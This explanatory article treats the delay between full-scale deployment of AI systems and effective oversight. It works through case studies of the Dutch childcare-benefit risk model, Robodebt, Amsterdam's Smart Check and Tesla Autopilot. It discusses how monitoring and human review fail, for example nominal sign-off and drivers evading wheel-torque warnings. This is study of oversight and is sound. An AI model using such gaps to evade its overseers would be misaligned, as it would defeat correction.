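# The interval between full-scale deployment of an AI system and effective oversight over it

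## What the interval is and how its length is measured

The oversight interval is the time from full-scale deployment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to effective oversight over it. Public agencies and companies use AI systems to score benefit claims, steer cars, rank job applicants and answer questions from the public. An organisation usually tries a system on a small group before putting it to ordinary use. Once the system is in ordinary use, a fault can recur across thousands of cases. Regulators, courts and outside researchers often learn of the fault much later, and someone with the power to stop the system may act later still.

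Full-scale deployment begins when a system leaves its pilot and handles its ordinary caseload or is open to its ordinary users. An agency that runs a model on one district's files is still in a pilot, and deployment becomes full-scale once every file passes through the model, whatever the agency calls it. The same test applies to internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. Such a model has left its pilot once it does the developer's everyday work.

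Effective oversight exists when someone who does not depend on the system's success can see what it does, judge it, and stop or correct it, and does so when needed. An inspector who may read the logs but cannot order a change does not meet this standard, nor does a court that has ample powers but has received no evidence.

### Oversight and control

Legislators and companies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the management and AI literature and found no settled meaning for either word. They propose to separate them by time and by function. Control is meant to prevent failures and is applied before or during operation, at the level of the machine and the people who run it. Examples include programmed limits on what a machine may do and shutdown procedures. Oversight is meant to detect failures, correct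 them, or give managers a reason to avoid future ones. It is either a review of what the system has done or a part of policy and governance. Examples include audits of logs, appeals against automated decisions, liability for damage and reports of near misses.

Oversight and control can be hard to tell apart. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release, as oversight, but they add that it prevents nothing unless somebody then applies a control. They also describe a factory line with a quality inspector at its end. Management can draw this as a single system that includes the inspector or as a machine with a separate overseer, and the inspector does the same work either way. An outsider therefore learns very little from how an arrangement is labelled. Effective oversight as defined above requires the distance and hindsight of oversight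 as well as the capacity to halt the machine, which belongs to control. This definition is also stricter than Manheim and Homewood's usage in one respect. They count a firm's internal management review as oversight, but here such a review does not end the interval if the reviewers depend on the product's success.

Manheim and Homewood warn that requiring a clerk to approve every output before it takes effect, though the strongest safeguard on paper, may supply only "a veneer of human oversight". The process is effectively automatic if the operator has laid down in advance when the clerk should object, or has built the process so that objections change nothing. The clerk may also lack the time to react before the damage occurs, or the knowledge to recognise an error, and attention fades after many routine approvals. Because the clerk sees one file at a time, they can also miss faults that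 are visible only in the aggregate, which matters particularly for the interval. For example, if a model wrongly refuses one group of applicants twice as often as another, no single file shows it. Manheim and Homewood hold that human approval can work where someone has designed for it, and that whoever deploys the system should give an argument that it does.

A law can similarly exist without providing effective oversight, so its adoption is a poor choice of date for the end of the interval. Legislatures usually allow a transitional period between a law's adoption and the date on which a duty binds or an authority can enforce it, and the system may run unchanged during that period. It may continue unchanged afterwards if the responsible authority has no staff, no right to see the records or no power to order a stop. Manheim and Homewood list gaps in jurisdiction, missing enforcement and reliance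 on laws that do not keep pace with what the systems can do among the ways in which governance fails.

### Three delays

The length of the interval is the sum of three delays. The detection delay runs from full-scale deployment to the first credible evidence of a fault. The decision delay runs from that evidence to a decision by someone with the power to act on it. The correction delay runs from that decision until the operator has fixed the fault or stopped the system.

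The division is useful because the delays have different remedies. Better records and access for researchers shorten the detection delay but may not shorten the decision delay, which depends on who has authority and whether they want to use it. The correction delay depends on how easily the operator can change or withdraw the system and how much other work relies on it. Setting the dates takes some judgement. A vague complaint is hardly credible evidence, but a warning is credible if it is specific enough for a competent person to check, even if it comes from an employee and nobody listens. If such a warning came before full-scale deployment, the detection delay is zero and the decision delay starts on the day of deployment.

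In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposed two similar measures of delay. Liu writes about robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, and mainly about their effects on work. Reporting latency is one indicator of how long deployment and its effects take to become reliably visible, which corresponds to the detection delay. Institutional response time runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, which corresponds to the decision delay.

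Liu's response time differs from the decision delay at both its start and its end. It starts only once somebody has verified the signal, so it excludes any months that an operator and its critics spend disputing a warning, which the decision delay includes. It ends when an institution changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme of adjustment or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it, which is a sound rule. But a formal review can last a year while the system runs as before, so the correction delay must be measured separately. Liu has no equivalent measure. The paper's third lag, the "distributive" lag, measures how long support takes to reach workers and regions that lose from the change, and such support compensates people without correcting the system.

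Liu proposes how to measure lags but reports no measurements. The paper's warning about reporting rules applies well beyond robots. An authority may respond quickly to every deployment it can see and still lag badly if its rules cover only a small share of deployments. Short delays in the known cases are not evidence of how it handles faults that were never reported.

### From time to exposure

The length of the interval matters because the system affects people or decisions during that time. The number affected is called the exposure.

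Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them wrong, or 1,000 a week. The first credible evidence of the errors appears after 26 weeks, the decision to act takes another 10, and the correction takes 4 more. The interval is 40 weeks long and, if use is steady, the exposure is 40,000 wrong decisions. Ending the interval 10 weeks earlier would prevent 10,000 of them, a quarter of the total.

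Now let use of the same system double every 10 weeks, smoothly, with the same error rate. Write r for the number of wrong decisions per week at the start, d for the doubling time in weeks and T for the length of the interval in weeks. The exposure E is then

E = r × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

With r = 1,000 and d = 10, the product of the first two factors is about 14,400. Over 40 weeks, use doubles four times, so the bracket equals 15 and the exposure is about 216,000. If the interval ends at week 30, the bracket equals 7 and the exposure is about 101,000. With use growing at this rate, shortening the interval by a quarter removes more than half of the wrong decisions.

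| Use of the system | Interval | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 weeks | 40,000 |
| Steady | 30 weeks | 30,000 |
| Doubles every 10 weeks | 40 weeks | about 216,000 |
| Doubles every 10 weeks | 30 weeks | about 101,000 |
| Doubles every 10 weeks until the warning in week 26, then steady | 40 weeks | about 158,000 |

Growth in use thus matters as much as duration. In the doubling case, the 10 weeks of decision delay produce about 87,000 wrong decisions, more than the roughly 73,000 from the 26 weeks before anyone noticed, and the final 4 weeks add another 56,000. Taking a week off any of the three delays prevents the same number of wrong decisions, because the interval ends a week earlier and loses its last and busiest week. The choice of where to save time should therefore depend on which delay is easiest to shorten, not on how many wrong decisions occur during each.

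An authority that has a credible warning but no proof yet may be unwilling to stop a system, but it could still cap use at its current level while it investigates. In the example, this prevents about 58,000 wrong decisions (bottom row of the table) without shortening the interval.

The model is crude. No system keeps doubling forever. An agency with a fixed number of claimants will be close to the steady case, while a new consumer product may resemble the doubling case for a time. Counting wrong decisions also treats all errors as equal, but reversible errors matter less than irreversible ones. Manheim and Homewood note, for example, that a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment.

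Where there is no better measure of supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers in the example see half of all decisions, recognise 40% of the wrong ones among them and correct 90% of those they recognise, the product is 0.18, so 820 of every 1,000 wrong decisions stand. This is a useful check on any claim that "humans review the system", but it ignores time, because an error corrected after two years counts as much as one corrected after two days. The three delays measure the time that the product leaves out.

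### Foresight, entrenchment and slow law

David Collingridge gave one general explanation for late control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Early on, they can change the technology but don't know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but change had become very hard because so many other technologies had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*,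 an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control.

The lack of early knowledge lengthens the time it takes to detect a problem, and entrenchment lengthens the time it takes to decide on a response and correct the problem. Wider use multiplies the errors per week and also makes the system harder to withdraw.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and relied on corrigibility instead. He argued that decision-makers should prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover, and whose harm they can eliminate, quickly and at little expense. This is close to recommending a short oversight interval. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and that a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring car exhaust. If prediction is impossible, developers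 can't tell whether the mistakes will be grave enough to justify the expense, so Collingridge's remedy also depends on prediction.

Croy himself holds that most technologies lie between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The same seems true of many AI systems. The tenth model that scores applicants is new software, but the ways such scoring goes wrong are already known, and an operator can budget for finding them.

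The pacing problem is a different explanation, based on the speed of institutions. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the thesis that law changes more slowly than technology. According to the book's introduction, Marchant supports this thesis by contrasting measures of exponential growth, such as the steady rise in computing power, with legal frameworks that assume a static world. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied duties in an air-quality statute to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Marchant also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, which widens the gap further. His chapter in the volume, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies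 and the Law* (2011), distinguishes problems that fall under outdated rules from problems that lack any meaningful oversight.

Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes him as generally an enthusiastic supporter of this gap. He was in a minority among scholars of technology policy, but a long interval does have supporters, who value what a new system does in the meantime.

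### Delay as a choice

The pacing problem explains delay well where rules are missing or obsolete, but poorly where an old rule already covers the conduct. For example, an agency that must give lawful reasons for refusing a benefit has that duty whether a clerk or a model does the calculation. In the foreword to Marchant and colleagues' volume, Peter French writes that institutions have been "unable or unwilling" to match the pace of technology. If they are unable, delay follows from the nature of technology, but if they are unwilling, it follows from decisions about money and authority that governments could make differently.

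Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that in the United States the delay comes from unwillingness to regulate. They describe a legal counterpart to technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed merging federal records into one database. Lawmakers and experts warned of the danger to privacy, and the plan was abandoned. In 1973 a government advisory committee wrote down principles that later became the foundation of data protection laws around the world: no secret databases, a right to see and correct one's own record, and no use of data beyond the purpose of its collection. Congress enacted them in 1974, but only for federal agencies. It left private companies to a series of narrow laws, including one on video rental records that passed after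 a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. This history fits poorly with Collingridge's argument, because lawmakers and experts foresaw the danger while change was still easy.

The same article reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an AI developer, suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. An authority that already has a suitable power can evidently act quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart do not offer this as a model. They cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find regulation by presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

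The objection is persuasive for the decision delay but weaker for the detection delay, since even a well-funded agency with every legal power has to wait until a fault leaves some trace. Ramzanali and Lenhart are also advocates of a new expert agency, and they argue from the history of one country. Speed still matters even if the delay is a choice, because the longer a government puts off creating an authority, the more use has grown by the time that authority starts work. The exposure calculation shows the effect of that growth.

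### What practitioners report

Evidence from practitioners suggests that both kinds of cause operate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system's behaviour once it is in at least partial operation. Monitoring in this sense can begin during a pilot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

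Three workshops took place in April and May 2025. One included 33 federal staff, another included 26 specialists from universities, industry and civil society, and the largest included 157 members of a NIST consortium. NIST puts the total number of outside experts at about 200. Alongside the workshops, a literature review grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The resulting catalogue of informed opinion does not rank the obstacles or estimate how many weeks any of them adds to the interval.

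Several obstacles make detection difficult. Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and many were unsure what to measure. Visibility is poor throughout the supply chain, where a developer may not know how customers use its model and a customer cannot see inside it. Privacy law and confidentiality promises can block the sharing of activity logs. Some technical difficulty would remain with any budget, because recognising a wrong output requires the right answer for comparison, and after deployment that answer is often late, expensive or unavailable.

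Human review capacity does not grow with rollout. Rao and colleagues describe the strain on review as new users and locations are added, and quote a researcher who doubts that people can keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. In the invented example, if one reviewer can check 500 decisions a week, 40 reviewers can cover the initial 20,000. After four doublings in 40 weeks, the system makes 320,000 decisions a week and would need 640 reviewers. Some operators hand part of the checking to another AI model. Participants asked how these automated judges should work with human ones but had no agreed answer.

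The remaining barriers have more to do with will and money. Participants described competitive pressure, a habit of moving fast even where mistakes have grave consequences, and weak incentives to report incidents. Monitoring is expensive, particularly for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and qualified staff are hard to find, including in federal agencies. These findings fit Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument better than Collingridge's, because a legislature or a board could change each of these conditions without learning anything new about the technology.

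Rao and colleagues also record a question from one of the workshops that monitoring alone cannot answer: "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Better measurement brings the first credible warning sooner, but where nobody outside the operator has the authority to respond, the decision delay starts earlier and lasts longer.

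## The Dutch childcare-benefit risk model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check, and for years the model rated applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. The scandal became public in 2018 and led the government to resign in January 2021.

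The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, and about 583,000 households received it in 2020. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax administration, pays in advance based on the parents' own figures and settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents get their money quickly, but the system is easy to abuse. From 2011 politicians pushed the department to fight fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

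### How the model chose applications

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020. Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to a few dozen indicators, including the distance between the home and the childcare location, the number of children, and whether the applicant held Dutch nationality.

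Each month the software compared all new applications and changes with the scorecard and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. An application scored high only if several indicators indicated higher risk. Low-scoring applications automatically became formal decisions, while the highest-scoring ones went to an official. Toeslagen staff gave two accounts of the cut-off. In one, officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. In the other, they checked everything above 0.8 and then worked down the list as capacity allowed.

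The official could check the data, call the applicant or ask for documents. Payment of the new amount could stop during the review, and Toeslagen paid any arrears once the official approved the application. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score.

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but the authority held that the restriction did not apply to the model because an official reviewed each selected file. The official's review therefore served as a legal safeguard, even though the official did not know why the model had selected the file. An official who handled one file at a time also could not notice that the model selected foreign nationals more often.

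The nationality indicator was crude because it recorded only whether a person had Dutch nationality, with dual nationals counted as Dutch. Entitlement depends on lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality can qualify, as can a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit, but the indicator raised their risk scores just as it did for someone with no right to the benefit. The authority pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with registration and residence status would have predicted entitlement better and discriminated less.

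According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the finance minister explained in the later penalty proceedings that the indicator came from findings in earlier enforcement work. Such findings depend partly on whom officials chose to check. If officials had checked foreign applicants more often, they would have found more errors among them, and a model trained on the results would have reflected the extra checking as well as any real difference in risk.

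### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which studies the model as a case of racial profiling, calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. The model influenced whom officials examined, but what happened to a family after that depended on rules and people.

Under the recovery rules, Toeslagen could reclaim the whole benefit and end future payments if the childcare contract lacked a signature or if parents paid their own contribution late or incompletely. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common, and poorer parents had to pay back more because they had received more. The scheme covers up to 96% of costs for a low-income household and about a third for a high-income one.

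Under another rule, if officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments, the usual way of repaying such a debt. Amnesty International reports that the threshold served only to speed up the handling of thousands of requests for payment plans. Families lost jobs and homes, and some parents fell ill or divorced.

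Officials made matters worse by often not answering parents who asked which document was missing. The department also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim large sums from parents whether or not the accusation against them was right.

A separate anti-fraud team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, investigated childcare agencies and the parents who used them. The team usually started from a tip. It sometimes looked up the model's scores to add to a file, but it did not use the model to select cases. Its staff routinely requested the nationality of the applicants involved. In one case in 2014, they retrieved data on 6,047 applicants because of their Ghanaian nationality. In its own summary, the team recorded no link between nationality and abuse.

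A rough count also suggests that most of the victims did not enter the process through the model. If officials received 100 high-scoring applications a month from January 2013 until the indicator disappeared in October 2018, the model sent them about 6,900, and it probably selected some of those correctly. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The figure of 6,900 is an upper estimate if the first account of the cut-off is right, but would be too low if the second is right. Nobody has published how many applications scored above 0.8.

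Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published odds ratios that compare how recipients of foreign descent and other recipients were treated. An odds ratio is the odds of selection in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference.

| Stage | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation by the CAF team | 16.10 | not available |
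| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The disparity was larger for the team of human investigators than for the model. But the nationality indicator alone cannot explain the model's high ratio, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the model counted them as Dutch. Other indicators must have contributed to the difference, perhaps because they tracked income or family size, so removing only nationality from the scorecard would not have made the model's selections even. The ratios also do not measure how much of the gap would remain between people with the same income and kind of childcare.

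### The warnings and why they failed

In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the Netherlands Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. Their warnings concerned advance payments and reclaims in general. Nobody outside the tax administration had yet described the model. Advisory bodies also cannot order a department to change its practice.

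On 13 March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at Toeslagen, gave the sharpest warning about the recovery practice in a memo on one of the CAF team's cases. She concluded that the department had acted wrongly towards the parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in the autumn of 2020. Palmen had the expertise and the access to files needed to judge the practice, but only the people responsible for it could act on her conclusion.

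In April 2017 an informant told the data protection authority that Toeslagen kept lists of Dutch parents' second nationalities and probably checked foreign nationals more often. A similar tip followed in July. Both tips were specific enough to test, so the first credible warning about the use of nationality dates from April 2017. The authority asked the tax administration, which replied in July that it held no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that both statements were untrue or incomplete.

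In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families, "No power play but fair play" (translated title), which found that the department had treated them disproportionately harshly. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend but cannot annul a decision or order compensation, and the ministry did not compensate the families at the time. In February 2018 the Ombudsman opened a second inquiry, into the risk profiles, but abandoned it in December. The data protection authority obtained copies of papers that the tax administration had sent to the Ombudsman, and these contradicted the administration's denial to the authority.

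From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws publicized the families' cases. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed the government for documents and answers. Their work brought the scandal wide attention, and the responsible state secretary resigned in December 2019. But the journalists and politicians depended on what the ministry chose to release, and Amnesty International found that neither group could obtain meaningful information about the model while it was in use.

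The data protection authority had stronger powers and could demand records, inspect systems on site and impose fines. Its inspectors visited Toeslagen in April 2019, two years after the first tip, and again in January 2020. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had misled the authority several times and had not always told the truth immediately, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. As late as June 2020, the administration disclosed another search that used applicants' nationality. The authority left this search out of its report, completed on 16 July, because investigating it would have delayed publication.

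Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in the same month. The committee heard witnesses under oath and delivered its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), on 17 December. The report blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration, as the government acknowledged in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and stayed on as a caretaker. Its resignation settled who was politically responsible, but by then most of the practices had ended.

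The criticism of the courts shows that an overseer can have independence, evidence and power and still fail to provide effective oversight. Judges were independent of the tax administration, had parents' files in front of them, and could overturn the administration's decisions. Yet for years they accepted its reading of the law, under which a small shortfall cost a parent the entire benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned this reading in October 2019, 31 months after Palmen's memo.

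### How long each delay lasted

The data protection authority examined three uses of nationality, and each has its own set of dates.

| Use of nationality | In ordinary use | First credible warning | Decision to act | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator in the risk model | 2013 | April 2017 | none before the correction | October 2018 |
| Searches by fraud investigators | 2013 | April 2017 | June 2019 | June 2019 |
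| Storage of Dutch citizens' second nationality | January 2014 | April 2017 | summer 2019 | June 2020 |

Toeslagen removed the indicator from the model in October 2018, 21 months before the authority's finding, because a routine retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. The department attributed the indicator's loss of predictive value to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced mistakes. Discrimination was not the reason for the removal, and the indicator might well have stayed if it had remained predictive. Between the removal and the finding, the model continued to run with other indicators.

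Measured up to that finding, the decision delay was 39 months, a little under half of the whole interval. The detection delay was between 40 and 51 months, depending on when in 2013 the model entered use. Every scorecard listed nationality as an indicator, so any outsider with the right to read one could have found it in an afternoon. The detection delay therefore differs from the kind Collingridge described, in which consequences are hard to foresee. The authority could not independently confirm the tax administration's statement that the indicator had been there since 2013, because the earliest surviving records of the model's training date from March 2016.

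The three delays are easiest to separate in the case of stored nationalities. Toeslagen no longer needed the data after January 2014, when the population register stopped recording second nationalities for Dutch citizens. Counted from then, the detection delay was 39 months, and the decision delay that followed was about 27. The correction delay was about 12 months, even though the fault was not in dispute and the correction only required deleting a field from the database. The department had copied the data into several subsystems, which still covered 1.4 million people in May 2018. The number had fallen to 110,000 by January 2020 and to about 370 by April.

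The decision delay mattered most for the families. They knew what was happening to them and said so in objections, appeals and complaints. By 2017, a lawyer in the department and the National Ombudsman had both confirmed it. Stopping the recoveries required no further discovery, only someone with authority who was willing to do it.

### Findings, fines and new institutions

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that all three uses of nationality were unlawful, and that two of them, in the risk model and in fraud investigations, were also discriminatory. It did not find racial discrimination, because in its view nationality did not indirectly reveal race or ethnic origin here, and the authority could not establish that Toeslagen had meant to distinguish by ethnicity or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty International disagrees and calls the model racial profiling, because nationality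 was used as a proxy for supposed cultural traits. Equinet's figures support the view that the effects differed by descent, whatever the intention.

The minister accepted the findings in September 2020. On 25 November 2021 the authority fined him €2.75 million. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist that the tax administration had kept across its departments. Both fines came after the practices had ended. Fines on a ministry also probably deter less than the same sums would deter a company, because they move public money from one government account to another.

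The government then built two institutions to make algorithms visible earlier. In December 2022 it opened a national algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use and state each one's purpose and legal basis. In January 2023 the data protection authority set up a unit to coordinate algorithm oversight. The unit gathers information on risks across sectors and brings supervisors together, but creating it gave the authority no new power to halt an algorithm.

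A register can shorten the detection delay only if it contains the systems that matter. The Dutch register began as voluntary, and the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that central government bodies had entered only about 5% of the AI systems they had told the auditors about. Privacy Web's *Amnesty overheid doet te weinig tegen etnisch profileren door algoritmes* reports that Amnesty International wants registration to be compulsory for algorithms that select people for checks or profile them for risk. Even a register entry would not necessarily have exposed the childcare model's flaws. An entry stating that Toeslagen "uses risk indicators to select applications" would have been accurate but useless, because a reader would have needed the list of indicators and the rates at which the model selected different groups.

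In 2023, after the scandal, journalists drew attention to another Dutch case. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had for about a decade used a discriminatory risk-profiling algorithm to select students for fraud checks. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) examines the case and lists the absence of proactive oversight among the failings.

In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. The call came more than five years after the cabinet resigned and suggests that the new institutions had not convinced everyone that such systems were under control. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are meant to add binding duties.

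### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, had a similar interval between deployment and effective oversight. The software took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, the software would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no earnings, and calculate a debt that did not exist. The recipient then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

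The government tested the scheme from 2015 and expanded it nationally in September 2016, soon sending up to 20,000 letters a week. By the time it ended, the scheme had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the pilot, that averaging income in this way would not comply with social security law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no new legislation was necessary. From March 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so the rulings set no precedent and attracted little attention, and the scheme continued. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about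 to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

Lawyers warned about Robodebt before its full-scale deployment, so the detection delay was zero, and the decision delay was 38 months. Robodebt is therefore a clearer example than the Dutch case of what happens when an operator ignores its own lawyers. It also shows that a transparent method does not ensure prompt oversight. Toeslagen officials could not explain their model's scores, whereas anyone could explain Robodebt's averaging rule in a sentence. Robodebt still ran for years after lawyers had identified the fault.

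### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city knew the history of the childcare scandal and tried to build a fair system. It left out nationality and other sensitive characteristics, chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning, and hired outside reviewers. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the experiment in June 2025.

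The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, although it had no direct information on nationality. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the difference. In 2023 the city tried the revised model on live applications for several months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The responsible alderman ended the project late that year, before the model had taken over the ordinary caseload.

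Several conditions made this decision easier than those Toeslagen faced. The city had decided before the trial what it would measure, including errors by group, so the evidence arrived within months and did not depend on an informant. An elected politician received the results and had promised to stop if the bias persisted. Caseworkers still handled applications the old way, so withdrawal disrupted nothing. There was no target for money recovered and no backlog of past decisions to reopen. The city lost its investment and suffered some embarrassment when it stopped. By the time the Dutch state admitted its mistake, it owed compensation to tens of thousands of families.

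A pilot does not guarantee that a faulty system will be stopped. The Australian government piloted Robodebt and expanded it anyway. A trial of a few months can also miss a fault that affects few people or appears only after retraining. Amsterdam's trial worked because it tested for the fault that mattered and because the person who read the results was free to reject the system.

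## Tesla Autopilot and the US road-safety regulator

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla car while the driver supervises. Tesla released it in October 2015. A driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated and found no defect. NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Throughout this period, NHTSA could demand records and order recalls, powers that the Dutch ombudsman never had over the childcare benefits.

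### The driver as supervisor

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system controls speed and steering together, but the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever necessary. Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Its two parts are a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a separate, more capable Tesla product that also handles city streets. It still needs constant supervision, and Tesla now sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

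A driver using Autopilot resembles a clerk who must approve every output of an automated process. Both become less attentive and see only one case at a time, but the driver may have only seconds to notice an error.

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) describes how the early Autopilot monitored drivers. Sensors measured the slight force of hands on the steering wheel. If they detected none for some time, the car displayed a warning. A chime sounded 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, and after another 5 seconds the car began to slow down. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than 900 metres in those 30 seconds. Because the sensors measured only force on the wheel, a driver could avoid the warnings while looking at a phone. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on anywhere.

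### Release without prior approval

Under the US system of self-certification, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency has to approve a model before it goes on sale. When Tesla released Autopilot, there was no federal standard for automated steering to certify it against.

NHTSA's main power is to order a manufacturer to recall cars already sold if they have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Under a 1975 appeals court ruling, a risk from misuse can count as a defect if the misuse is ordinary and foreseeable. This matters for driver-assistance systems, which can work as designed and still lead drivers to look away.

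Tesla could add Autopilot to cars it had already sold by sending them software over the mobile network, whereas a new mechanical part reaches the road only as fast as people buy new cars. Full-scale deployment therefore dates from the October 2015 release, when ordinary owners could use the system on ordinary roads.

European regulators must approve such systems before drivers may use them. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote was due in December 2026 at the earliest. In the United States, at least 15 crashes involving a test version of FSD had happened by the end of August 2022. Prior approval moves the delay to before deployment. It spares the public from undetected faults but makes people wait for any safety benefit, which would be a serious drawback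 if Tesla's claims about its crash rates are right.

### No defect in 2017

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver did not brake or steer. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 June. It tested the car's automatic emergency braking, asked a dozen other manufacturers about theirs, and subpoenaed Tesla's records of other Autopilot crashes. None of the manufacturers had designed its emergency brakes to respond to crossing traffic, so NHTSA did not treat the Tesla's failure to brake in Florida as a defect. The comparison was fair, but this shared limitation left an attentive driver as the only safeguard against this kind of crash.

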